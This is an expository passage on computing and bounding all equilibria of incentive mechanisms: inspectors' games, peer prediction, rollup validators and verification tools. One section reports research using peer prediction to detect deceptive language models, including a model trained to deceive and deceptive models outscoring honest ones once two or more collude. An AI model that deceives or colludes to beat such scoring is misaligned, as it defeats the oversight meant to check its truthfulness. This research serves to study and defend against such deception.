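According to the program's manual, lrslib's *lrsnash* (2024), the input is the size of the game followed by the two payoff tables. For the inspectors, these are the line "3 3", the first inspector's payoffs (9 7 1, 8 10 0, 2 0 10) and the second inspector's payoffs (9 8 2, 7 10 0, 1 0 10). The rows are the first inspector's choices in both tables, so the second table is the first with its rows and columns swapped. Entering the same table twice would describe a different game. The program calculates with exact whole numbers, which matters because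 the test checks whether payoffs are equal, and rounding can make equal payoffs differ or different payoffs match. A faster version limited to 64-bit numbers stops if a number grows too large. The order of the two tables can change the running time considerably, so the manual suggests running large problems both ways at once.

### Why there is no eighth equilibrium

The shape of the polytope gives a check on the list of seven. Euler's formula for solids is corners − edges + faces = 2. Three edges meet at each corner and each edge joins two corners, so a polytope with V corners has 3V/2 edges. With six faces, V − 3V/2 + 6 = 2, which gives V = 8. One of the eight corners is (0, 0, 0), where the inspector plays nothing, so it doesn't correspond to any strategy. Each of the other seven can belong to at most one equilibrium, because its missing labels determine its partner. A 3-by-3 game therefore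 has at most seven equilibria, and the inspectors' game has exactly seven.

The argument applies only to nondegenerate games, in which no mix of k strategies has more than k best responses. The inspectors' game is nondegenerate because each fixed strategy has a single best response, and all three strategies give the same payoff only against a mix that uses all three. A game with randomly chosen payoffs is almost always nondegenerate.

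Von Stengel also proves that a nondegenerate two-player game has an odd number of equilibria, so an analyst who finds an even number in such a game has missed at least one. Finding an odd number doesn't show that the list is complete, since the three fixed equilibria of the first table were not all of its equilibria.

### How long the list can get

Adding a fourth strategy, checking and then reporting the opposite, raises the number of equilibria in the inspectors' game from seven to 11. All seven old ones remain equilibria because reversed reporting earns less than the strategies used in each of them. The four new ones match the four that involve honest checking, but with truthful and reversed reporting swapped and "fine" and "faulty" swapped. In one of them, both inspectors reverse their reports with probability 3/4 and otherwise always say "faulty", and each earns 8.5.

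The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the size of a game. In the simplest case, a coordination game, two players choose from the same n strategies and earn a fixed reward only if their choices match. For any non-empty set of strategies, it is an equilibrium for both players to pick from that set with equal chances, so the game has 2^n − 1 equilibria. The factory would have the same problem if it asked inspectors to sort items into ten grades instead of two and still paid for agreement. There would be 1,023 equilibria in which nobody looks at an item, because checking costs money and doesn't make an inspector more likely to match someone who is guessing blindly.

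Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured that no nondegenerate n-by-n game has more than 2^n − 1 equilibria. Others proved this for games up to 4 by 4. In 1999, von Stengel disproved the conjecture for larger games with a 6-by-6 game that has 75 equilibria. The general version of his construction gives about 2.414^n equilibria. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2024) settled the 5-by-5 case, where the maximum is 31.

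The next table compares the work of the two methods with the length of their output. The second column gives the number of pairs of equal-sized supports, and the third gives the largest number of corners one polytope can have.

| Strategies per player | Support pairs | Corners, at most | Equilibria of the coordination game | Equilibria in the largest known constructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
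| 4 | 69 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 251 | 42 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 923 | 112 | 63 | 75 |
| 10 | 184,755 | 4,004 | 1,023 | 2,003 |
| 15 | 155,117,519 | 341,088 | 32,767 | 115,255 |

The number of support pairs grows by a factor of about 4 with each extra strategy, and the number of corners by about 2.6. No method that lists every equilibrium can do much better than listing corners, because in some games nearly every corner is an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, 2026) constructs such games for tables with a fixed number of rows and a growing number of columns.

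They also found that a 4-by-5 game has at most 17 equilibria, although the corner count allows 26. This is partly because every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, and equilibria at neighbouring corners always have opposite signs. The signs cannot alternate around a face with five sides, so at least one of its corners is not an equilibrium. Ickstadt and colleagues used this to discard most of the possible polytopes, and had a computer try all 362,880 ways of labelling each remaining pair.

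The record-breaking games need payoffs that vary hugely in size and are also very precise. Ickstadt and colleagues call these games numerically brittle and think they are unlikely to arise in practice. Long lists of equilibria could still realistically occur, because the coordination game is an ordinary pay rule and the expected number of equilibria in some kinds of random games also grows exponentially.

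### Ties and infinite families

Incentive mechanisms are often degenerate, because their rules pay the same amount in many different situations. Suppose the factory lets inspectors decline an item and pays each of them 5 whenever at least one declines. Suppose also that one inspector declines with some probability and otherwise tosses a fair coin between "fine" and "faulty". The other then earns 5 on average by declining or by making either report blindly, and 4 by checking. If both inspectors behave like the first, they are therefore in equilibrium, whatever their probabilities of declining. There are infinitely many such equilibria, one for each pair of probabilities, and together they form a square.

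Basic support enumeration doesn't handle this. It only checks supports of equal size, so it misses the equilibrium in which one inspector always declines (one strategy) and the other always tosses the coin (two strategies). Even when the supports are the same size, the equations can have infinitely many solutions.

The polytope method still works, but it has to match whole faces or edges, not just corners. Von Stengel explains that the equilibria then fall into finitely many families, which can all be described by a finite list of "extreme" equilibria, the corners of the families. The square above has four: both players always decline, both always toss, or either one always tosses while the other always declines. Every other equilibrium in the family mixes these.

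A reviewer can also rate the damage only at the extreme equilibria. When one player's mix changes and the other's stays fixed, expected damage changes linearly, so the highest damage in a family of equilibria always occurs at one of its extreme equilibria.

### Large tables with simple payoffs

Tables grow quickly because each strategy is a full plan. If inspectors can see which shift made an item, they can choose among the four strategies separately for each shift. Two shifts give 16 plans, and five give 1,024. Even 16 is too many for *Solve a Bimatrix Game*, the online solver from Avis and colleagues, which takes at most 15 strategies per player.

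The payoffs in such a table are much simpler than its size suggests. An inspector's earnings depend on the colleague only through two numbers per shift: how often the colleague says "fine" about fine items, and how often "faulty" about faulty ones. One measure of this simplicity is the table's rank, the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be made by scaling and adding. In the four-strategy inspectors' table, the column for reversed reporting equals the "fine" column plus the "faulty" column minus the honest column, so the rank is 3. With five shifts and 1,024 plans, the rank is at most 11.

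Feinstein, Löhne and Rudloff (2025), in *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games*, shrink a game with low-rank payoff tables before solving it. They combine the two payoff tables into one, factor it into thin tables, and use the factors to describe each mix of hundreds of strategies by a few coordinates. They then solve the resulting small game, in which each player chooses a point from a restricted region, and translate the answer back. The translation is exact if the original tables can be rebuilt from the small ones, as they could in most of the experiments. Ten random games with 500 strategies per player and payoff tables of rank 2 took about 10 seconds each to solve in reduced form on a desktop computer.

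The small game has the same families of equilibria as the original, but not always the same number of extreme equilibria. In an 8-by-9 example, both games had four families, but the original had 16 extreme equilibria and the small game had 12. A reviewer should therefore translate the families back to the original game before rating their extreme equilibria. The large tests also used rank 2, so they don't show how fast the method would be at rank 11.

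Low rank doesn't guarantee a short list of equilibria either. In *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012), von Stengel constructed n-by-n games that have 2^n − 1 equilibria even though the two players' payoff tables add up to a table of rank 1.

### Three or more players

With a third inspector, the chance that both colleagues check an item is the product of two probabilities. This makes the equations nonlinear, so the best-response solids no longer have flat faces and the corner method does not apply. Algebraic methods can in principle find every equilibrium of such games, but they are slow and sensitive to rounding.

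Equilibria in fixed strategies remain easy to list. A game with six players and six strategies each has only 46,656 combinations, and a computer can test them all. In *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025) searched games of up to this size for the fixed combination that leaves players the least to gain by deviating. The search never took more than two seconds.

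Mixed equilibria are the hard ones to find. Černý and colleagues rewrite the best-response test as a single quantity to minimise. For each strategy, they multiply its probability by the amount its payoff falls short of the player's best payoff, then take the largest of these products. This quantity is zero exactly when the players are in equilibrium. Their algorithm first finds a good candidate with a fast local search. It then divides the space of all probabilities into regions and calculates a lower bound on the quantity in each one. If the bound is higher than the best candidate's value so far, the algorithm discards the region. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats. An analyst who stops it early gets an approximate equilibrium and a limit on how much any player could gain by deviating.

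The algorithm solved all 96 test games, which had up to six players. With an hour per game, the two rival methods that also guarantee an answer each solved about a fifth. But the algorithm stops after finding one equilibrium and its probabilities. If that equilibrium is the intended one, the reviewer learns nothing about any harmful ones.

### Asking for one bad equilibrium

A reviewer may only need to know whether the mechanism has an equilibrium in which the factory learns nothing, or any equilibrium besides the intended one, but answering these questions is no easier in general. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that several such questions are NP-hard for two-player games, including whether some equilibrium gives the players at least a certain payoff and whether there is more than one equilibrium. No known method solves an NP-hard problem in a manageable time for every large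 input. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that the questions stay hard when both players face the same table, as the inspectors do, and that even approximating the highest total payoff of any equilibrium is hard.

These results concern the worst cases among large games, and an analyst can easily list every equilibrium of a table with a dozen strategies per player. Someone who suspects a particular harmful equilibrium can confirm it in moments with the best-response test, but showing that none exists requires the full list or a proof from the mechanism's special structure. For small games, an analyst can also give some optimisation software a goal along with the equilibrium conditions. Černý and colleagues mention programs that look for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and a reviewer could use the same approach to look for the one that does the most damage.

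### What the software guarantees

Gambit, a free software package for game theory, has a function that computes all mixed-strategy equilibria of a two-player game. It returns an error if the game has more than two players. By default, the function calculates with exact fractions. A decimal option is faster but less precise, so exact fractions are better when ties matter. The function can also use lrsnash to do the computation.

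Many solvers look for a single equilibrium, so analysts should make sure that they are using a function that lists every equilibrium. The best-known algorithm for finding one, by Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson, can start from any strategy of either player, but running it from every start can still miss equilibria. Von Stengel mentions a 3-by-3 game, due to Robert Wilson, that has three equilibria, yet all six starts lead to the same one.

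Even a complete list covers only the strategies in the analyst's table, so a list made from the inspectors' three-strategy table would leave out reversed reporting.

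## Deriving all equilibria by hand when the mechanism has structure

Programs that list every equilibrium need a payoff table, and most real mechanisms have too many participants to write one out. Some mechanisms have enough structure that an analyst can instead find or bound all their equilibria with algebra, for any number of players. This is easier, for instance, when a player's best response depends on the others only through a single probability, as in peer prediction, or when each player's incentive to act always rises, or always falls, as more of the others act.

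### How peer prediction pays

Peer prediction pays a person for a report that nobody can verify, such as an opinion of a restaurant, based on how well that report predicts another person's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett found every equilibrium of the version in which each person observes one of two signals.

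In their example, a restaurant's quality is the probability that it satisfies any given diner. Nobody knows the quality, but everyone, including the designer, knows that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2/5 and 4/5. A good meal is evidence of high quality, so a diner who had one puts the chance that another diner also did at 28/45, or 62.2%. A diner who had a bad meal puts the chance that another diner had a good one at 17/30, or 56.7%. Even a disappointed diner expects most others to be satisfied, and so would do best to say "good" under the factory's rule, which pays for agreement.

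Peer prediction avoids this with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happened, in a way that makes the forecaster's true belief the best forecast. One example is the Brier score. In the version Kong and colleagues use, someone who forecasts an event with probability q receives 1 − 2(1 − q)² if it happens and 1 − 2q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p then expects

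1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(q − p)²,

which is highest at q = p. Because no other forecast does as well, the rule is strictly proper.

Each diner reports "good" or "bad", and the designer converts the report into the forecast that an honest diner with that experience would make, which is 62.2% for "good" and 56.7% for "bad". The designer then picks another diner at random, scores the forecast against that diner's report, and pays the first diner the score.

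| | The other diner reports "good" | The other diner reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Report "good" | 0.715 | 0.226 |
| Report "bad" | 0.624 | 0.358 |

If everyone else is honest, a diner who had a good meal expects 0.530 from saying so and 0.524 from lying. After a bad meal the truth pays 0.509 and the lie 0.503. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays 0.52 on average. But if everyone always says "good", each diner earns 0.715, and nobody gains by switching to "bad", which would pay 0.624. Everyone always saying "bad" is an equilibrium too, at 0.358. (Kong and colleagues remark that both of these equilibria pay 1, which does not fit their own payment table.)

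### The break-even belief

Let x be the probability a diner assigns to the other diner reporting "good". Reporting "good" then pays 0.226 + 0.489x on average, and reporting "bad" pays 0.358 + 0.267x. The two are equal at x = 0.594, which Kong and colleagues call q*. The best report is "good" when x is above q* and "bad" when it is below. The diner's own meal affects the best report only by changing x.

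An analyst can therefore draw the whole game as a square, called the best-response plot. Each strategy the other diners might follow is a point in the square. The horizontal coordinate is the probability that someone who had a bad meal assigns to hearing "good" from another diner, and the vertical coordinate is the probability that someone who had a good meal assigns to it. Honest reporting is the point (0.567, 0.622), always saying "good" is (1, 1), always saying "bad" is (0, 0), and reversed reporting is (0.433, 0.378). Every mixed strategy lies in the parallelogram with these four corners.

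A vertical and a horizontal line at 0.594 divide the square into four regions, each with its own best response: honesty in the upper left, always "good" in the upper right, always "bad" in the lower left, and reversed reporting in the lower right. A strategy that everyone follows is an equilibrium if its point lies in a region, or on a border, where every report it can produce is a best response. Honesty and the two constant reports are always equilibria. Reversed reporting is not an equilibrium here, because its point lies in the lower left, where a diner would do better to say "bad" every time.

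The remaining equilibria are mixed. One is where the two lines cross, and a diner is indifferent after either a good or a bad meal. The others are where an edge of the parallelogram crosses a line. On the edge between honesty and always "good", for example, diners who had a good meal say so, and those who had a bad one lie with some probability. If they lie 6% of the time, the chance of hearing "good" after a bad meal rises from 0.567 to 0.594, which makes them indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

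| Says "good" after a good meal | Says "good" after a bad meal | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.715 |
| 100% | 6% | 0.532 |
| 35% | 100% | 0.523 |
| 100% | 0% (honest) | 0.521 |
| 59% | 59% | 0.516 |
| 96% | 0% | 0.511 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.358 |

The honest equilibrium ranks fourth of seven. In the third-ranked equilibrium, diners with bad meals always say "good" and most diners with good meals say "bad", so the reports mislead a designer who takes them at face value.

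The number of equilibria depends on where the point for reversed reporting falls. If it lies in its own region, reversed reporting is an equilibrium and the edges cross the lines once more, so there are nine equilibria. If it lies on the border, there are eight, and otherwise there are seven. The equilibria depend on the scoring rule only through q*, so a designer can change the payments a great deal without adding or removing an equilibrium.

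### Why the diners can't play different strategies

So far every diner has followed the same strategy. The inspectors also all followed the same strategy in each of their equilibria, but a reviewer learned this from a complete list of those equilibria. Kong and colleagues prove that this holds for every equilibrium of peer prediction with any number of players.

Suppose that in some equilibrium Ann's point lies above the horizontal line and Bob's below it. Ann must then sometimes say "good" after a good meal, and Bob must sometimes say "bad" after one. Each of them faces the average of everyone else's points. These averages differ only in that Bob's includes Ann's point and Ann's includes Bob's, so Bob faces a higher average than Ann. Since Ann is willing to say "good", her average is at least 0.594. Bob's is therefore above 0.594, and he should never say "bad" after a good meal. This contradicts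 the earlier conclusion that he sometimes does, so the two must be on the same side of the line.

A similar argument, with a few more steps in some cases, works for the vertical line, so all the diners' points lie in one region. If a diner mixes two reports, they must be indifferent between them, which requires the others' average to lie exactly on a line. None of the others can be across that line, so all of them must be on it. It follows that all the diners have the same point.

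The proof assumes only that there are two signals, that people share a correct belief about how the signals occur, and that seeing a signal makes a person think it more common among others. The number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of signals, and Kong and colleagues left the case of more than two signals open.

### Making honesty pay best

Their repair leaves the other equilibria in place and tries to make them pay less than honesty. The designer first chooses a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than every equilibrium except the two constant reports, then adds a fine to make those two pay less as well.

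For the restaurant, the best rule pays 1 if both diners say "bad", 0.681 if both say "good", and nothing if they differ. This is the factory's rule with unequal rewards, and the smaller reward for "good" makes up for good meals being more common. The break-even belief hardly changes, so the seven equilibria are the same to the nearest percentage point, but their payments change.

The fine applies to a diner whenever all the *other* diners give the same report. A diner can't influence the others' reports, so the fine takes the same amount from each of that diner's strategies and doesn't change the best responses or the equilibria. If the fine instead applied when all reports, including the diner's own, were the same, diners would have a reason to dissent, which could create new equilibria and destroy the honest one.

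Honest diners sometimes pay the fine too, because they may all have had good meals. With 19 diners, the chance that the other 18 all had the same experience is about 0.19%, which is just small enough for the proof. The table uses a fine of 0.6.

| Equilibrium ("good" after a good meal, after a bad meal) | New rule, no fine | New rule, fine of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "good" | 0.681 | 0.081 |
| 100%, 6% | 0.4265 | 0.4248 |
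| 35%, 100% | 0.4151 | 0.4147 |
| Honest | 0.4277 | 0.4266 |
| 59%, 59% | 0.4053 | 0.4052 |
| 96%, 0% | 0.4265 | 0.4260 |
| Always "bad" | 1 | 0.4 |

Honesty now pays most, but its lead over the nearest rivals is only about 0.001. Kong and colleagues prove that no other scoring rule with payments between 0 and 1 gives a larger lead before the fine. Real diners are unlikely to notice such a small difference, but the nearest rivals are also nearly honest, so confusing them with honesty would do little harm. Honesty's lead over the constant reports matters more, and it grows quickly with the number of diners. With 40 diners, an honest group almost never agrees unanimously, so the designer can raise the fine to 1 or more while barely reducing what honesty pays.

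The number of people needed for the fine to work depends on what everyone knows beforehand. Kong and colleagues also tried a restaurant whose quality lies between 0.5 and 0.9, which they chose as an unfavourable case because it makes unanimous praise more likely. They say at most 30 people are needed, but the condition in their theorem gives 35.

The factory could not use this repair. With two inspectors, "all the others" is a single colleague, whose report always counts as unanimous, so both would pay the fine every time. Hiring more inspectors would not help, because checking always reveals an item's true condition and honest inspectors would be unanimous about every item.

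The repair also requires the designer to know how likely each signal is. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that without this knowledge no mechanism can guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than relabelling, in which everyone swaps the names of the signals in the same way and then reports truthfully under the new names. With two signals, relabelling is reversed reporting. Their mechanism for designers who lack this knowledge asks each person for a signal and a prediction of the others' signals. It pays individuals for agreeing with one another and the group for disagreeing, so people who collude on a common answer raise their individual pay but lower the group's. Honesty then pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy, except the relabelled ones, which pay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural because it requires extreme coordination.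 If the two signals are equally common, even a designer who knows the probabilities can't make honest and reversed reporting pay differently.

### What people do

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on how people play such a mechanism, using workers recruited online in 2014. Players imagined that they were children at a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave gummy bears otherwise. Each player privately received a sweet and made a claim to a clown about which kind it was. The clown paid between $0.10 and $1.50 according to everyone's claims. Groups played 20 or 30 rounds and could not talk, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. The instructions made clear that any claim was allowed. Each player received $1 plus the average payment per round.

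The researchers ran four payment rules and a flat rate, and analysed 824 games.

| Payment | Players | Uninformative equilibria by the end | Honest equilibrium by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 for matching on M&M's, 1.20 on gummy bears | 3 | About 46% of games, all saying "M&M's" | About 5% of games |
| 1.50 for matching on either | 3 | 36%, all saying "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Unanimous claims are not an equilibrium | 4 | Under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split, 11% apparently on random claims | None |
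| Unanimous claims pay 0.15, honesty about 0.50 | 4 | Under 2% | None |
| Flat 0.90 per round | 1 | Does not apply | Two thirds of players honest in every round |

Under the first rule, players earned an average of 1.13 a round, compared with 0.91 for honest play, so gaming the rule was profitable. Under the second, players tended to settle on claiming gummy bears although both sweets paid the same, probably because gummy bears were slightly more common and honest groups drifted towards them. The last two peer-prediction rules are directly relevant to the repair by Kong and colleagues. Both kept players away from unanimous claims, the fourth by paying less for them than for the truth, but neither made any group honest. Under either rule, about a fifth of players or fewer told the truth throughout, and many seem to have found the payments too complicated to work out.

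Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction can do harm when honesty takes no more effort than scheming. Their design favoured flat pay in some ways. Honest reporting took no effort, flat-rate players played alone and so had no one to copy, and nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium. The result applies less to the factory than to opinion surveys, because an inspector on flat pay would have no reason to check anything.

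Later evidence is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 mechanisms and the experiments on them. In the most promising test, by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2021, 1,284 people made forecasts. Those paid for matching a reference group were more accurate than unpaid forecasters and almost as accurate as those paid against the actual outcomes. But the members of the reference group had excellent forecasting records, so participants probably treated the group as a stand-in for the truth. The participants were also not playing against each other, so the experiment could not show whether they would have settled on a useless answer.

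Other experiments told participants that honesty would maximise their pay without explaining the mechanism, which works quite well. One asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. They said 77% when nothing depended on the answer, 47% when told that a scoring system rewarded honesty, and 44% when the donation was real. Lehmann points out that such experiments test the statement, not the mechanism, and that the statement is not strictly true, because honesty pays best only if the others are honest. Lehmann considers the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend any of these mechanisms for practical use yet.

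### Language models as the reporters

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on questions that a supervisor may not be able to answer. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer twice, before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model scores the difference

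log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

so an answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what others will say. The expert may be much weaker than the models it scores.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on peer-prediction scores from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the lost accuracy. The usual method, in which a model judges the answers, did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Peer-prediction scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics and physics, but hardly at all in the humanities.

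They prove that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof covers only one model deviating at a time, but the experiments show what can happen when several do. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but better when two or more were. With a much smaller expert, honest models mostly scored better even then, for reasons that are not fully clear. Models that share training data may well share errors, so a group of them could form a dishonest majority without agreeing to.

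### When each player's incentive rises with the others' actions

Saying "good" becomes more attractive to a diner the more others say it. Economists call games with this property supermodular, or games of strategic complements. In these games, a simple procedure finds a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and all others lie between them.

In a simple example, 100 blockchain operators each decide whether to keep a computer online. At least 67 must be online for blocks to become final. An operator who is online earns 1 a day, plus 0.1 for every other operator online, because the coins are worth more when the network is more secure. Ten operators have running costs of 0.5 a day, 20 have costs of 4, 50 have costs of 6, and 20 have costs of 15.

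Starting with nobody online leads to the lowest equilibrium. An operator who joins alone earns 1, so the ten with the lowest costs join. Anyone else who joined would earn 2, less than the next-lowest cost of 4, so the process stops with 10 online. Starting with everyone online leads to the highest equilibrium. Each operator earns 10.9, so the 20 with the highest costs leave. The remaining 80 earn 8.9 each, which covers their costs, so they stay.

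Both outcomes are equilibria, and the one with 10 operators is harmful because the ledger stalls. The procedure also bounds all other equilibria, including mixed ones. The ten cheapest operators are online in every equilibrium, because joining is profitable for them even if nobody else does. Every operator can therefore count on at least those ten, and the same reasoning repeats at each step up. Working down from the top in the same way shows that the 20 most expensive operators are never online. A few lines of arithmetic therefore bound the equilibria of a game with 2^100 combinations of choices. In 1990 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that the bounds apply even to players who have not settled into an equilibrium, as long as they discard strategies that can't be best and expect others to do the same.

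If the lowest and highest equilibria coincide, there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the basic payment rises from 1 to 3.1. Starting from nobody, the ten cheapest participants join, then the next 20 join because they would earn 4.1, and then the group of 50 joins because they would earn 6.1. Starting from everyone, the 20 most expensive still leave, because they earn 13 and their cost is 15. Both procedures end with 80 participants, so the stalled ledger is no longer an equilibrium of any kind.

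The bounds exclude nothing in the restaurant example, because the extreme equilibria there are the two constant reports. The bounds may also fail if the incentive does not always rise. Many blockchains, for example, divide a fixed reward among the operators online, so each newcomer lowers the others' pay. An analyst has to check that this effect never outweighs the gain from a more secure network.

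### Validators who leave the checking to others

Checking someone else's work often has the opposite structure, because each person has less reason to check when more others do. Liu and Zeng's *Games in Public Announcement* (2025) studies this in optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from a main blockchain and post only the results there. A result becomes final unless someone proves it wrong within a set period. The aggregator who posts the result and the validators who may check it all put down deposits.

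Suppose an aggregator earns B = 2 for a block if it is honest, and would gain Z = 900 from a false result if nobody noticed. If a validator proves the result false, the aggregator loses its deposit S = 100 and the validator receives half of it. A validator earns T = 2 whenever a block becomes final, checked or not, and checking costs C = 1.

With one validator there is no equilibrium in fixed strategies. If the validator always checks, the aggregator is honest, and checking is a waste. If the validator never checks, the aggregator cheats, and checking would pay. Both must therefore mix, and each mix has to leave the other side indifferent. The aggregator is indifferent when the validator checks with probability

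(Z − B)/(Z + S) = 0.898.

With δ for the validator's share of the deposit, here a half, the validator is indifferent when the aggregator cheats with probability

C/(δS − T) = 1/48, or about 2.1%.

A false result thus becomes final in about one block in 470, and the average loss is 1.91 per block. A validator could also challenge results without checking them. If the rules required no proof and didn't fine wrong challenges, the validator would do this whenever checking cost more than 1.92. Rollups generally require proof, which rules this out.

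Two validators split the reward of 2, and if both check, they also split the payment for catching a fraud. Liu and Zeng also fine a validator, say 4, for endorsing a false result that the other one catches. There are two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, both validators check 68% of the time, the aggregator cheats in 2.8% of blocks, and the average loss is 2.59. In the second, one validator checks 90% of the time and the other never does, the aggregator cheats in 2.0% of blocks, and the average loss is 1.87. The second kind exists if what a free-rider loses when the other validator catches a fraud (the fine plus the lost reward, here 5) is at most half of what a lone checker receives for catching one (half is 25 here).

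Two active checkers protect the system less well than one. They often have to share the payment, so checking is worth its cost to them only if the aggregator cheats more often. Each false result is as likely to slip through as with one checker, with probability (S + B)/(S + Z), or 10.2%, because that probability leaves the aggregator indifferent between cheating and not cheating.

Liu and Zeng extend the result to any number of validators. In every equilibrium, zero or more validators never check and the rest check at random. The average loss changes monotonically with the number of validators who check. With ten validators and the payments above, it rises from 1.84 when one does all the checking to 3.61 when all ten take part. Adding validators can therefore make a rollup less safe, unless one of them checks every block for reasons of its own, which makes cheating unprofitable and stops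 the losses.

For a single validator the average loss per block is

C/(δS − T) × (S + B)Z/(S + Z).

The loss is proportional to the cost of checking, so halving that cost halves the loss. Raising the deposit from 100 to 900 cuts the loss from 1.91 to about 1.01. The loss also rises with Z, the amount an attacker tries to take, and would be 1.06 at Z = 100. Since the aggregator chooses Z, Liu and Zeng propose a subsidy for attackers who get caught, so that in equilibrium they prefer to attempt smaller thefts. The subsidy reduces the loss from the remaining fraud, but some fraud remains because validators who are paid only for catching cheats stop checking when there are none to catch.

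## Searching mechanisms too large to list

Many mechanisms are too large for a payoff table and too irregular for the algebra that worked on restaurant ratings and rollups. An analyst can still ask narrower questions about them. Verification software can check whether a property holds in every equilibrium of a model, or whether a protocol's intended course of play withstands cheating. If the model is too complicated for that, the analyst can have simulated players search for ways to exploit the mechanism for profit.

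### Testing a property in every equilibrium

Engineers often verify software by model checking, in which a computer tests whether a property, such as "funds never stay locked", holds on every path the system could take. This test is too strict for a mechanism, because some paths require participants to act against their own interests. Rational verification tests the property only on paths that can result from a Nash equilibrium.

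*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for this called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment). The user writes each participant as a small program that picks an action at every step, and gives it a goal in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the payment eventually arrives". A participant either reaches its goal or fails, so goals can't express larger and smaller gains. The user writes the property to check in the same language, and EVE determines whether it holds in some equilibrium or in every equilibrium.

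Suppose each inspector's goal is for the two reports to agree on every item, and the property is that the inspectors report every faulty item as faulty. The property holds in some equilibrium but not in every one, because the inspectors reach their goals if both report honestly and also if both always say "fine".

Both questions reduce to whether a system has any equilibrium at all. The standard method adds two players who each choose heads or tails at the start. One reaches its goal if the property holds or the choices match, and the other if the property holds or the choices differ. When the property holds, both are satisfied. When it fails, one of them loses and would have won by switching its choice, so the outcome isn't an equilibrium. The enlarged system therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one in which the property holds. The property holds in every equilibrium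 of the original exactly when the same test, run on the property's negation, finds no equilibrium. The method works because EVE considers only deterministic strategies. If the two players could choose at random, they would be in equilibrium even when the property fails.

To test whether an equilibrium exists, EVE considers each possible set of winners, meaning participants who reach their goals. For each loser, it finds the states from which all the others, acting together, could keep that loser from its goal. Finding these states requires solving a parity game, a two-sided game on a graph that known methods can solve. EVE then looks for a path on which all the winners reach their goals and any loser who left the path would land in a state where the others could block it. Following such a path is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by leaving it.

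The problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so the work can grow like 2^(2^n), where n is the size of the description. That is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. If there are more than two players and they can't see everything that happens, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it in every case.

*Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) studies a version of the problem that suits mechanisms well. One player, the leader, can represent the mechanism. The leader follows a fixed strategy, and the question is whether every rational response by the other players gives the result the leader wants. The difficulty depends on what the players want. If they care about their average reward over an endless game, the problem is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means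 that an analyst can quickly confirm a harmful equilibrium given the right evidence, but may need an impractically long time to rule one out. If each player has to keep a running balance from falling below zero, as in many systems that handle money, the problem is undecidable. Checking whether a given combination of strategies is an equilibrium is usually much easier.

Many analysts prefer subgame-perfect equilibria, which must be Nash equilibria from every point the game could reach and so exclude empty threats. This stricter definition can also be easier to check. For games of limited length with chance and simultaneous moves, *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) proves that a computer can verify a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a reasonable amount of memory, while verifying a Nash equilibrium takes exponential time in the worst case.

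Brice and colleagues point out that a bad design can pass under this definition. Some average-reward games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the statement "every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the property" is vacuously true of them. Brice and colleagues propose a stronger test that considers the responses that come closest to being rational. Systems in EVE can lack even a Nash equilibrium, as the coin trick shows, so an analyst should first check that one exists.

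When EVE finds that a property holds in every equilibrium, the result covers all the deterministic equilibria of the model, including ones nobody has thought of. No other method in this section gives as strong a guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover random strategies, or any player or action missing from the model.

### Three tests on a game tree

Payment protocols depend on amounts, which EVE's yes-or-no goals can't express. In *CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023), the user describes a protocol as a tree in which players take turns and see all earlier moves. Payoffs at the ends of the tree can contain symbols, such as *a* for an account balance, so one analysis covers every possible balance. Some symbols stand for infinitesimals, which are smaller than any sum of money and represent minor matters such as the inconvenience of waiting. The user marks one path through the tree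 as the honest one, and CheckMate then tests three properties.

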